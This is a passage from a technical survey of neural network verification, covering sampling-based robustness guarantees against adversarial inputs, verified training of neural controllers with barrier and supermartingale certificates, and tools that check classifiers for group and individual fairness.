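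The experiments covered 20 networks and ran on an ordinary desktop computer. The largest tests used two ImageNet networks with about 37 million hidden neurons each, and let every colour value change by up to 4 of its 255 steps. DeepPAC used 121,600 samples per image. With ten classes, it reported 30 of 50 images as robust for one network and 29 for the other, taking about 29 minutes per image. With all 1,000 classes, it reported 10 and 6, taking about 13 minutes. The 1,000-class test was faster because DeepPAC fitted only one function, for the strongest rival class at each point, but that function is less linear and so harder to fit. In the ten-class test, the PGD attack found a counterexample for only one image per network, so about 20 images per network remained undecided.

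DeepPAC can also find counterexamples by checking the point where the fitted function is largest. Li and colleagues tested an image recognition service from the Chinese internet company Baidu on the service's own sample photograph of a dandelion. After 49,600 samples, DeepPAC could not report robustness within a radius of 5/255. The point it suggested was a real adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky".

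Several of the same researchers applied this approach to driving systems in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022). They fit a simple model to a system's behaviour in a simulated traffic scenario and proved safety properties of that model. The properties carry over to the original system with a probabilistic guarantee. Jun Sun's group at SMU instead learns Markov chains to check fairness.

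### Rare inputs and deliberate attacks

The main objection to sampling is that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO on 12 MNIST networks, using an error rate of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.999 for both tools. PROVERO usually approved a radius of more than 100/255, within which PGD easily found adversarial examples. DeepPAC's radius was mostly between the radius ERAN could prove and the radius at which PGD found adversarial examples. PROVERO's answers could still be correct, because a set in which less than 1% of inputs are adversarial can contain adversarial examples.

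A linear classifier shows why the gap is so large. Suppose it has 2,500 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, and the correct class leads by 0.5. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.01 in the worst direction removes the lead, since 2,500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.5. Random shifts mostly cancel out. If each input moves by a random amount of up to r in either direction, r has to reach about 0.37 before the classifier gets 1% of samples wrong. A sampling test with a 1% threshold would therefore accept a radius about 37 times as large as the one an attacker needs.

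*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports the same effect for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and shows that the gap depends on how sharply the boundary between classes curves.

DeepPAC would find the right radius in the linear example, because its function would fit Δ exactly. But it can miss a small region where the rival class wins. If Δ is −1 everywhere except in such a region, and the region makes up one hundred-thousandth of the input set, 2,182 samples have a 98% chance of missing it. If they do, the fitted function is −1 everywhere with λ = 0, and DeepPAC reports the network as robust. This is consistent with its guarantee, but an attacker who can follow the network's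 gradients might still find the region.

Baluta and colleagues raise the objection themselves and give two replies. The first concerns randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. One misclassified copy does no harm, so the share of adversarial inputs matters more than the distance to the nearest one. A network whose nearest adversarial example is far away can even be the worse choice for smoothing if it misclassifies most inputs beyond that distance.

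Their second reply is that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is very hard to determine for large networks, because attacks keep improving and verifiers time out. They instead propose "adversarial hardness", the largest radius at which PROVERO finds the share of adversarial inputs to be below 0.1%. Across their networks, its average correlation with the distance PGD needed to find an adversarial example was 0.86. They caution that adversarial hardness is not the same as the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

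The correlation was weaker in later tests. *ProCerDCL* compared a similar radius, based on a 1% threshold, with the results of a different attack across 24 combinations of network and dataset. The average correlation was about 0.55, but for ResNet-type networks on ImageNet it ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, so hardness is a doubtful guide to how well a large network would resist an attack. Searching for the largest radius also weakens the guarantee, because each radius tested has its own chance of error. With 22 to 32 tests at 99% confidence each, the guaranteed confidence in the final radius was only 68% to 78%.

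The guarantee is more useful when nobody is trying to cause a failure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) associates worst-case robustness with security, and the probability of failure with reliability and safety, where keeping a risk below an accepted limit may be enough. Huang and colleagues add that the worst-case answer is often uninformative. In a well-trained ImageNet network they cite, more than 90% of the regions tested contained adversarial examples at a radius of only 2/255, whereas a raindrop on a camera can change an image by much more.

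Software faults are another case without an attacker. *ProCerDCL* checks whether a network still gives the same answers after a compiler has converted it to run faster. In one test, a known compiler bug changed only 52 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary images. The tool detected the bug near each of the 30 images tested, after a median of about 1,000 samples per image.

### What the sampling distribution changes

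Every result from sampling applies to a particular distribution of inputs. PROVERO accepts any distribution the user can sample from, but its robustness tests, like DeepPAC's, drew inputs uniformly from those within a given distance of the original input. Uniform sampling concentrates the tests on large changes. For an image with 784 pixels, only about 0.04% of the inputs within distance r are also within 0.99r, so a tester who samples at one radius learns almost nothing about smaller changes.

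The share of violations can fall as the radius grows. *ProCerDCL* gives an example of a network that takes a single number as input and fails only when that number's distance from 0 is between 1 and 2. The network fails on half of the inputs within a radius of 2 around 0 but only 5% of those within a radius of 20, so a test with a 10% threshold would reject the smaller radius and approve the larger one.

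Small technical choices can also change the certified radius. PROVERO's standard procedure lets random changes push pixels outside the normal brightness range. When *ProCerDCL* kept pixels within that range on an MNIST network, the certified radius became 1.55 times as large, because the black background could not get darker and half of the noise there was cancelled.

A user can choose a distribution to match a particular camera's noise, but usually doesn't know exactly what that noise looks like. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and Wuhan University, describe the usual uniform and Gaussian choices as merely illustrative. They instead search a set of plausible distributions for the one under which the network does worst. The resulting score is never higher than that for any single distribution in the set. If the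 set includes every possible distribution, one of them always picks the same adversarial example, so the score equals worst-case robustness.

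## Training and verifying neural controllers

The verification methods described so far check how a network responds to one input. A network that balances a pole or steers a car responds many times a second, and each response affects the next input. Its designers want a guarantee for the whole run, for example that the pole never falls. Much of the Chinese research on this problem comes from Min Zhang's group at East China Normal University. The group changed how the controller is trained instead of building a stronger verifier.

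### The closed loop

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state s lists the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. At each step, the controller π reads the state and chooses an action, and the plant moves to a new state

s′ = f(s, π(s)),

where f describes the physics. Designers usually train π by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. The basic verification question is whether any run that starts in a given set of initial states can enter an unsafe state.

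Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next. The errors can grow quickly. Suppose s is a single number, the plant computes s′ = s + a, and the controller sets a = −0.5s. The true next state is 0.5s, so states that start in [−1, 1] shrink towards zero. A verifier that bounds the controller separately finds that a lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and adds the two ranges, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The next step gives [−2.25, 2.25]. After ten steps the computed range is about [−58, 58], although every true state is within 0.001 of zero.

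Polar and Verisig 2.0, two leading tools of the early 2020s, avoid this error by replacing the network with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. But the error interval is never zero for a real network, and each step starts from a set that earlier errors have widened. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two state variables in which Polar's error interval for the network grew from [−0.98, 0.98] at the third step to [−4.47, 4.47] at the fourth.

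### Training on cells

In 2022, Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, removed the need to bound the network at all. Their method is a form of CEGAR with the training inside the loop:

1. Cut the range of each state variable into intervals. This divides the state space into boxes, or cells.
2. Train the controller on cells. The network receives the lower and upper ends of the current cell's intervals instead of the exact state, so it gives the same action throughout the cell. The plant still moves from its exact state.
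3. Build a finite graph of the closed loop. For each cell, look up the action, compute a box that contains every possible next state, and draw an arrow to each cell that overlaps this box.
4. Run a model checker on the graph to test properties such as "always stays in the safe range" or "eventually reaches the target".
5. If a property fails, split the cells where it fails and resume training with the finer cells.

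In a simple example with one state variable and two cells, x lies in [−1, 1] and the plant computes x′ = 1.5x + a, where a is the controller's action. Without a controller, x would drift away from zero. The left cell is [−1, 0) and the right cell is [0, 1]. If training produces the action 0.6 for the left cell and −0.6 for the right, the left cell moves to [−0.9, 0.6) and the right cell to [−0.6, 0.9]. Both ranges lie within [−1, 1], so x stays there forever. The proof needs only two runs of the network, whatever its size.

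The graph can also produce false alarms. With these actions, every run that starts in the right cell enters the left cell within five steps. But the right cell has an arrow back to itself, so the model checker reports a run that stays there forever. Trainify doesn't test whether a counterexample is real, because a cell doesn't record which initial state led to it. Trainify splits the cell in either case, which can add rounds of training.

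Some plants require finer cells. If the plant follows x′ = 3x + a, each of the two cells expands to a width of 3, and no single action can fit the expanded cell into [−1, 1]. With four cells of width 0.5, the actions 2.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −2.25 move every cell into [−0.75, 0.75].

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control tasks. For comparison, they trained controllers with the same network sizes in the usual way and checked them with Verisig 2.0. The table shows one property per task. Where they tried two networks, it shows results for the larger one. A higher reward is better.

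| Task | State variables | Property | Trainify, time per check | Verisig 2.0 on the usual controller | Reward, Trainify and usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | Reaches the hilltop | 29.1 s | Proved in 3,709 s | −110, −111 |
| Pendulum | 2 | Angle stays within 90° | 1.2 s | Not supported | −131, −133 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Stays in range for a set number of steps | 3,266 s | Not supported | 500, 500 |
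| B1 | 2 | Reaches the target | 66 s | Proved in 28.2 s | −117, −118 |
| B2 | 2 | Reaches the target | 1.3 s | Unknown after 55.3 s | −27, −24 |
| Tora (a cart on a spring) | 4 | Stays in range for a set number of steps | 1,242 s | Proved in 6,829 s | 50, 50 |

Training on cells reduced reward little or not at all. Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, while Verisig 2.0 proved eight. Verisig 2.0 did not support six of the other eight, and simulations of the remaining two violated the property, so the property probably did not hold for them. The difference therefore doesn't show that Verisig 2.0 was too imprecise. Trainify's times are averages per round, so the total is higher when a task needs several rounds.

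The clearest advantage is that a larger network barely slows the check. On the mountain car, going from two layers of 16 neurons to two of 200 raised Trainify's verification time from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds and Verisig 2.0's from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. The cells also made the controllers less sensitive to moderate sensor noise, because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same cell as the true state.

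### Following the reachable set through the cells

BBReach, a tool Tian and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, uses controllers trained on cells but computes reachable sets instead of a graph. At each step, it cuts the current set along the cell borders, runs the network once for each piece, and bounds where the plant can go under the fixed action the network outputs. Then it merges neighbouring boxes.

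If x starts in [−0.2, 0.4] in the first two-cell example, BBReach would cut this interval at zero. The left piece moves to [0.3, 0.6) and the right piece to [−0.6, 0]. Together, these are exactly the true set. Merging them into [−0.6, 0.6] would add the gap between 0 and 0.3, so BBReach merges only boxes that are close together and nearly aligned. In the experiments, the number of boxes grew rapidly without merging.

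The tests covered 28 networks on seven tasks with two to six state variables. Each run had to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. BBReach verified all 28 networks, Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11. Half of the networks used ReLU, which Verisig 2.0 does not support.

BBReach was much faster than Polar and Verisig 2.0 on large networks. For an adaptive cruise control task with six state variables and a network with four layers of 100 tanh neurons each, it took 15 seconds on one processor core, compared with 677 for Polar and 2,617 for Verisig 2.0. Polar was faster on some small networks, such as the one for B1, where it took 3 seconds and BBReach took 43. Tian and colleagues report a speedup of up to 182 times over Polar, but this compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. On one core each, the largest speedup was about 45 times.

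These comparisons measure the training method and the verifier together. BBReach checked controllers trained on cells, while for the same tasks the other tools checked ordinary controllers, which may be harder to verify.

### A linear rule in each cell

A single action per cell is a crude way to control a machine, so good performance may require very small cells. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, give each cell a linear rule instead:

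a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The network reads the cell and outputs the coefficients b, c₁, c₂ and so on. After training, the tool LinCon runs the network once per cell and records the coefficients, and the network is then no longer needed. Flow*, an existing program for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, can then compute the reachable set. In the unstable example above, where x′ = 3x + a, constant actions needed more than two cells. The linear rule a = −3x needs only one cell and sends every state to zero in a single step.

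On B2, linear rules reached the required reward with four cells, compared with 100 for constant actions. LinCon verified all 26 networks in the main test, while Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified nine. On a task with three state variables and a tanh network of four layers of 200 neurons, LinCon took 3.3 seconds, Polar took 157 seconds, and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds.

The most striking result is for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. LinCon computed 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, whereas Polar and Verisig 2.0 had completed only two steps by the two-hour limit. But LinCon used a single cell for this task, so the controller it verified was just one linear rule for each control input. Reinforcement learning had found a good linear controller, which is useful, but the result doesn't show that the method can handle many cells in 12 dimensions.

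### Dimensions and other limits

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten intervals per variable make 100 cells with two variables, 10,000 with four and a trillion with 12. Verification is the bottleneck, because the verifier has to visit every cell that a run might reach. During training, the network's first layer can compute the current cell directly from the state. This is one reason Trainify took 3,266 seconds per check on the cart and pole but about a second on the pendulum.

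Halving a cell in all n dimensions would make 2ⁿ smaller ones, so Trainify splits a cell only along the variables that the property mentions. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable states can still explode, and suggest using larger cells with linear rules.

All three tools also need an exact formula for the plant, so a proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the formula describes it accurately. Trainify's graph describes the state only at the end of each step, while BBReach and LinCon also cover the motion within the step.

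More fundamentally, none of these tools can check a controller already trained in the usual way. Jin, Wang and Zhang, also at East China Normal University, work around this by extracting a simpler policy with a finite set of decisions from a trained network and running a model checker on that policy. The proof applies only to the extracted policy, so an engineer would have to install it in place of the network.

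The other option is a tool that analyses the network itself. Such tools have improved since Verisig 2.0 came out in 2021 and Polar in 2022. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop competition with four entrants, none of them from China or Singapore. One entrant, CROWN-Reach, combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial models of the plant and refines the result by branch and bound.

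Researchers at Nanjing University have also built verification into training. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), they report that their method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks. They concede that Trainify's checks should be faster because it does not need to analyse the network's internals.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without following the plant step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, state the conditions for a plant that moves in discrete steps:

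- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) for every state s and its successor s′, with a fixed λ between 0 (excluded) and 1.

If B(s) is at most zero, the third condition makes B(s′) at most zero too, so a run that starts in a state where B is at most zero never reaches one where B is positive.

In the first two-cell example, suppose the initial states lie within 0.5 of zero and the unsafe states lie more than 0.95 from zero. Then the function B(x) = |x| − 0.9 is a barrier certificate, which proves safety for runs of any length. It is at most −0.4 on the initial states and above 0.05 on the unsafe ones. Every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state within 0.9 of zero, so B(x′) ≤ 0 and the third condition holds with λ = 1.

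For real plants, finding B is the hard part. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train two networks together, one for the controller and one for B. The team, led from Southwest University in Chongqing, worked with plants whose state changes continuously over time, so the third condition becomes that B must decrease along the motion wherever B = 0. This prevents any run from crossing from the safe side to the unsafe one.

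Training penalises sampled states that violate a condition. A penalty of zero does not guarantee that the states between the samples satisfy the conditions, so an SMT solver has to check the whole region. In the example of a car that follows a straight path, the solver could not verify the first pair of networks, although training had removed every violation in the samples. It succeeded after the researchers required the third condition to hold with a small margin and retrained the networks.

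A controller verified as safe can still perform poorly. The first verified controller kept the car within the limit of 5 units from the path, but the car settled far from the path, and the team had to add terms to the training objective to bring it closer. The test cases were small, with two or three state variables and ten neurons in the barrier network. If training finds no certificate, the user still does not know whether the controller is safe.

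### Certificates for random dynamics

Real sensors are noisy, so a controller sometimes acts on a wrong reading. A barrier certificate can allow for this by requiring the third condition for every possible value of the noise. With enough noise, however, some runs may fail, and then no such certificate exists. A supermartingale certificate instead bounds the probability of failure. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one.

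| | Barrier certificate | Supermartingale certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All states | – | B(s) ≥ 0 |
| Initial states | B(s) ≤ 0 | B(s) ≤ ε, for some ε up to 1 |
| Unsafe states | B(s) > 0 | B(s) ≥ 1 |
| Each step | B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) | Expected value of B(s′) ≤ B(s), from every state that is not unsafe |
| Conclusion | No run becomes unsafe | A run from s₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(s₀) |

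As a simple example, suppose a gambler starts with 2 coins, wins or loses one coin with equal probability in each round, and stops on reaching zero. The unsafe state is 10 coins. The function B = coins/10 meets all the conditions, because its expected value never changes. It starts at 0.2, so the gambler avoids reaching 10 coins with probability at least 80%, and the true probability is exactly 80%.

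The tool UniQQ, by Zhi and colleagues at East China Normal University and their partners, tries the two kinds of certificate in turn. It first looks for a barrier certificate that holds for all permitted noise. If it finds none, it looks for a supermartingale certificate. If the resulting probability is too low to be useful, as it may be when noise eventually causes a failure in almost every run, UniQQ limits the number of steps. It then allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step, and if B is at least 1 on the unsafe states, the plant stays safe for T steps with probability at least

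1 − (B(s₀) + cT).

For example, if B(s₀) = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is at least 85%. A separate certificate gives an upper bound on this probability, so the user can see how much uncertainty remains.

Certificates avoid the growth in error over time, but checking them can still be expensive in high dimensions. UniQQ checks the condition on the expected value at the points of a grid. Between grid points, it relies on Lipschitz constants for B, the plant and the controller. B must therefore fall by an extra margin of

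τ · L_B · (1 + L_f(1 + L_π))

at each grid point, where τ is the grid spacing and the L terms are the three Lipschitz constants. Large constants call for a finer grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of cells does.

Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four systems with two to four state variables, namely the pendulum, the cart and pole, B1 and Tora. In simulations, none of the systems that UniQQ had proved completely safe failed. Adding simulation results to the training objective tightened the probability bounds by up to 47.5%. Checking some conditions over several steps together, which lets B rise temporarily, cut verification time by 25% on average.

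With linear bounds, a verifier can check a condition over a whole region instead of at single points. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies these bounds to control barrier functions, a related kind of certificate used to restrict a controller to safe actions.

Before joining SMU, Đorđe Žikelić also helped to develop a certificate for plants that must reach a target as well as stay safe. To guarantee success with probability p, the function must meet these conditions:

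- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 on the initial states.
- It is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states.
- Its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, from every state outside the target where the function is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the function must be at least 10 on the unsafe states. It must also fall steadily, which drives the plant to the target. Without this condition, a plant that never moved would pass the check.

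### Checking only the boundary

In 2022, Bai Xue at ISCAS and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used set-boundary analysis, a different approach to reachable sets that checks only the boundary of the input set.

Checking only the boundary of the input set is enough if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous, invertible function whose inverse is also continuous. Such a network maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the output set. If the output boundary lies in the allowed set, and the allowed set has no holes, then all the outputs are allowed. For a square of inputs with each side divided into ten, the verifier bounds the outputs over 40 short edges instead of 100 small squares. The bounds are also tighter, because one of the two inputs is fixed along each edge.

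Checking only the boundary of an input region can give wrong results when the network is not invertible. For example, the small ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which on [−1, 1] is 1 at both ends but 0 in the middle. A verifier that checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that the output is always at least 0.5. For networks that are not invertible everywhere, the method can skip only the interior regions where the network is locally invertible.

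A controller alone usually fails the condition, because it maps several state variables to one or two actions. The complete step from s to s′ has as many outputs as inputs, so it may still be invertible. But training on cells tends to make it non-invertible, because the action jumps at the cell borders. In the first two-cell example, −0.2 and 0.6 both move to 0.3.

The saving also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Dividing each side of an n-dimensional box into k pieces gives kⁿ pieces in total and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ on the boundary, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n. With 12 state variables, that requires at least 25 pieces per side.

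## Checking neural networks for fairness

Neural networks also help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Fairness concerns how protected attributes such as race, sex and age affect these decisions. Groups at SMU, NUS and Zhejiang University have built tools to check fairness, but the tools don't all check the same property.

### Two definitions

Individual fairness requires that changing only a protected attribute never changes the decision. If s is the protected attribute and x is everything else about a person, then

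N(x, s) = N(x, s′) for every x, s and s′.

A verifier can check this with two copies of the network that receive the same x but different values of s. A counterexample is a pair of people who differ only in, say, gender and get different decisions.

Group fairness compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome. It requires

|P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)| ≤ ξ

for every pair of groups and a chosen tolerance ξ. These are probabilities, so the answer depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the network.

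Neither individual fairness nor group fairness implies the other. A lender that ignores gender and rejects anyone with a career break is individually fair, but it will approve a smaller share of women than men if women are more likely to have taken a break. If a lender instead approves men with even application numbers and women with odd ones, it approves half of each group, but every decision depends on gender.

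### Learning a Markov chain from the network

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, check the second property by sampling. The four researchers worked at SMU, Huawei's Singapore office and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their method learns a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one:

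1. Choose the states. There must be a start state, one state for each group and one for each decision. The user can add states for other features or for hidden neurons.
2. Run random inputs through the network and record each one's path, such as "start, woman, approved".
3. Estimate each transition probability from how often the inputs took that step. Keep sampling until every state has enough visits to limit the error to ε with confidence 1 − δ.
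4. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the chance of reaching "approved" from each group's state.
5. Compare the largest gap between groups with ξ.

Suppose the chain gives approval rates of 0.62 for men and 0.50 for women, and the tolerance is 0.10. The gap is 0.12, so the network fails. But each rate may be off by up to ε, so the gap may be off by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.005, the true gap lies between 0.11 and 0.13, and the verdict holds at the stated confidence. With ε = 0.02, it lies between 0.08 and 0.16, so the network might be fair. Confirming the failure requires ε below 0.01, which takes roughly 26,000 samples per group under the paper's formula at 95% confidence in the rates.

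The algorithm compares the estimated gap with ξ without allowing for error in the estimate. With ε = 0.005, it would pass a network with an estimated gap of 0.095, although the true gap could be 0.105. A cautious user would add 2ε to the estimate before comparing it with ξ.

The experiments used a tolerance of 0.10, a permitted error of 0.01 in the gap and a confidence of 90%. They tested six-layer fully connected networks on the first three datasets below. On the last, they tested a recurrent network with eight memory cells that labels online comments as toxic or not.

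| Dataset | Protected attribute | Largest gap | Result | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 0.0313 | Pass | 2,850 | 1.0 s |
| Census income | Race | 0.0588 | Pass | 12,500 | 4.1 s |
| Census income | Age | 0.0498 | Pass | 23,500 | 6.3 s |
| German credit | Gender | 0.0274 | Pass | 2,850 | 1.0 s |
| German credit | Age | 0.1683 | Fail | 22,750 | 6.7 s |
| Bank marketing | Age | 0.0156 | Pass | 27,200 | 6.3 s |
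| Jigsaw comments | Religion | 0.0756 | Pass | 35,250 | 29.6 min |
| Jigsaw comments | Race | 0.0007 | Pass | 30,550 | 27.3 min |

The sample counts look too small for the stated error. To check the Census network for gender fairness, the formula requires about 55,000 samples of women alone, but the table lists 2,850 samples in total. A sample of 2,850 would limit the error in the gap to about 0.06 instead of 0.01. The gender result would still pass with this larger error, but by the same calculation, the true gap for race could be slightly above 0.10.

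With only group and decision states, the method amounts to counting approvals in each group. With extra states, the chain for a recurrent network can contain loops, so it covers inputs of any length. Extra states can also help locate the cause of a failure. For each range of values of a feature or neuron, the sensitivity analysis multiplies three numbers: how often inputs reach that range, how often it leads to a given decision, and how much the groups differ in reaching it. If half of all applicants have a high income, 80% of those get approved, and men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one, then high income contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. The feature's score is the sum of these products over its ranges.

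On the Census network, capital gains had the highest score of any input feature. This is hard to interpret if the inputs came from the method's default distribution, which draws every feature independently and uniformly. Men and women would then have the same capital gains apart from sampling noise, and the third number would be close to zero. Scores for hidden neurons don't have this problem, because the values of those neurons can depend on gender.

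Sun and colleagues then adjusted the weights of the most sensitive neurons. The race gap on the Census network fell from 0.0588 to 0.0225, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.5%. The age gap on the credit network fell from 0.1683 to 0.1125, but the network still failed the test. CARE, another repair tool, uses causal analysis to find the responsible neurons.

### Justicia and the choice of population

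*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021), a paper from NUS, Chalmers University in Sweden and Inria in France, checks fairness using logic instead of sampling the model's decisions. It uses stochastic satisfiability, in which some variables in a logical formula are random and a solver computes the probability that the formula is true.

Their example is a decision tree for health insurance, with fitness and income on scales from 0 to 1. It accepts fit applicants with an income of at least 0.29 and unfit ones with an income of at least 0.69. In the population as a whole, 41% are fit, 93% reach the lower income limit and 9% reach the higher one. If these features are independent, the acceptance rate is

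0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.43.

Age isn't an input to the tree, so this calculation gives the same rate for every age group. But older people in this population are richer and less fit, so the tree still discriminates heavily by age. With each age group's own probabilities, the rate is 0.72 for people under 40 and 0.19 for people 40 and over (the paper prints 0.18).

The most serious objection to fairness results that assume independent features is that a network that never receives the protected attribute always passes, however strongly it relies on a substitute such as fitness. Sun and colleagues reply that their method samples from the actual distribution when the user supplies one, but their tests on three tabular datasets used uniform, independent features. Toolkits such as Singapore's AI Verify instead measure rates on a fixed dataset.

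FairSquare, an earlier American verifier, can handle populations with correlated features. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tested it on independent features and on two versions of a Bayesian network, which describes how features depend on one another. Ghosh and colleagues report that FairSquare put the ratio between the two age groups' acceptance rates at 0.99, while the true ratio was 0.26. The population model they gave it is therefore a more likely cause of the error than the solver.

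Justicia can also search combinations of protected attributes. The solver finds the combination with the highest acceptance rate, and a second run on the negated formula finds the one with the lowest. On the Census data, the ratio of lowest to highest rate fell from about 0.9 for five racial groups to 0.3 for 40 combinations of race, sex and age. The quick version of this search uses the same feature probabilities for every group. Using each group's own probabilities requires checking the groups separately, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes.

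Justicia handles classifiers written as Boolean formulas, decision trees and linear classifiers such as logistic regression. On four datasets, it took at most a second per model, while VeriFair, a sampling-based verifier, took up to 296 seconds. Ghosh and colleagues left deep networks to future work, so Justicia is not a direct alternative to the Markov-chain method. For neural networks, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method by Boetius and colleagues that computes upper and lower bounds on the group probabilities.

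### Searching for unfair pairs

Researchers from Zhejiang, SMU, NUS and Huawei introduced ADF in 2020 to search for violations of individual fairness. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends ADF from tabular data to text and describes its two phases.

ADF's global phase starts with a record from the dataset and a copy that differs only in the protected attribute. If both get the same decision, ADF changes other features to try to push the two records to opposite sides of the decision boundary. It chooses these changes using gradients, which measure how the network responds to a small change in each feature, and makes the same changes to both records so that they still differ only in the protected attribute. The local phase starts with a pair that gets different decisions and changes features that have little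 influence on the output, so the new pair will probably get different decisions too.

When testing the Census network for gender discrimination, ADF found 47,644 discriminatory samples, while AEQUITAS, an older tool that relies on random changes, found 2,930. ADF's local phase produced most of its samples by varying 334 samples from the global phase, so the total is a poor measure of how common unfair treatment is. When each tool had 500 seconds, ADF found 4,164 samples and a method based on symbolic execution found 280. Retraining networks on the samples reduced discrimination on the tabular datasets by 57% on average.

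ADF is a testing tool, so like any attack program it can disprove fairness but not prove it. *Latent Imitator* (2023) also notes that the generated people may not be realistic. ADF keeps each feature within its own range, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations, such as a teenager with a doctorate.

Sun and colleagues' Census network has the same type of architecture as ADF's and almost the same accuracy, yet it passed the group test for gender. The two results are compatible. When the features are independent, the other features are distributed the same way among men and women, so the gap between their rates cannot exceed the share of people whose decision would change if their gender did. Taken at face value, the gap of 0.0313 means that at least 3% of the sampled people would get a different decision if their gender changed.

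### Certifying individual fairness

Proving that a network is individually fair requires checking every possible input, not just a small region around one. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) splits the input space into parts, removes the neurons that are always inactive in each part, and passes the smaller networks to an SMT solver. Of 25 networks, many of them common in fairness testing, the tool found 19 unfair, could not decide six, and verified none as fair.

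*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes the share of people whom a network provably treats fairly. The tool runs a symbolic interval analysis like ReluVal's twice on each part of the input space, once for each value of the protected attribute. It certifies the part if everyone in it gets the same decision, and otherwise splits it further. In a hiring example with 30 pairs of applicants, the tool cannot certify the whole set at once. After a split on interview score, it certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5, and after another split, the six with a score of 3, so the network provably treats at least 60% of the pairs fairly. FairQuant often finished in seconds on networks where Fairify ran out of time after 30 minutes.

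Kim and colleagues also explain why a robustness verifier can't check fairness by treating the whole input space as one large ball. It would then have to prove that everyone gets the same decision, and a network with that property would be useless. Instead, they gave the verifier α,β-CROWN two merged copies of the network. It found counterexamples in seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

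In *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), Zhang and Sun of SMU try to make the network fair from the start. They begin with weights so close to zero that Fairify can verify the untrained network. This took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets. During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with another value. If gender, for example, were replaced so often that it became pure noise, using it would not improve the network's predictions. A theorem gives the conditions under which an update preserves fairness.

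The finished networks treated every test record fairly on all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, compared with between 25.6% and 96.8% of records under ordinary training. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points on Compas, a dataset on reoffending, and by half a point or less on the others. But the theorem guarantees fairness only in expectation, while training uses a finite sample at each step, and a small deviation could change a decision near the boundary. Zhang and Sun ran Fairify only on the untrained networks, so the evidence that the finished ones are fair is limited to the theorem and the test records.

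*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that starts from people whom an existing network treats unfairly. It uses interval bounds and mixed-integer programming to change the network until everyone similar to each of those people gets the same decision. The proof of fairness covers only these sets of similar people. Across the full datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by 95.9% on average, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier repair method.

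### Which kind of fairness to verify

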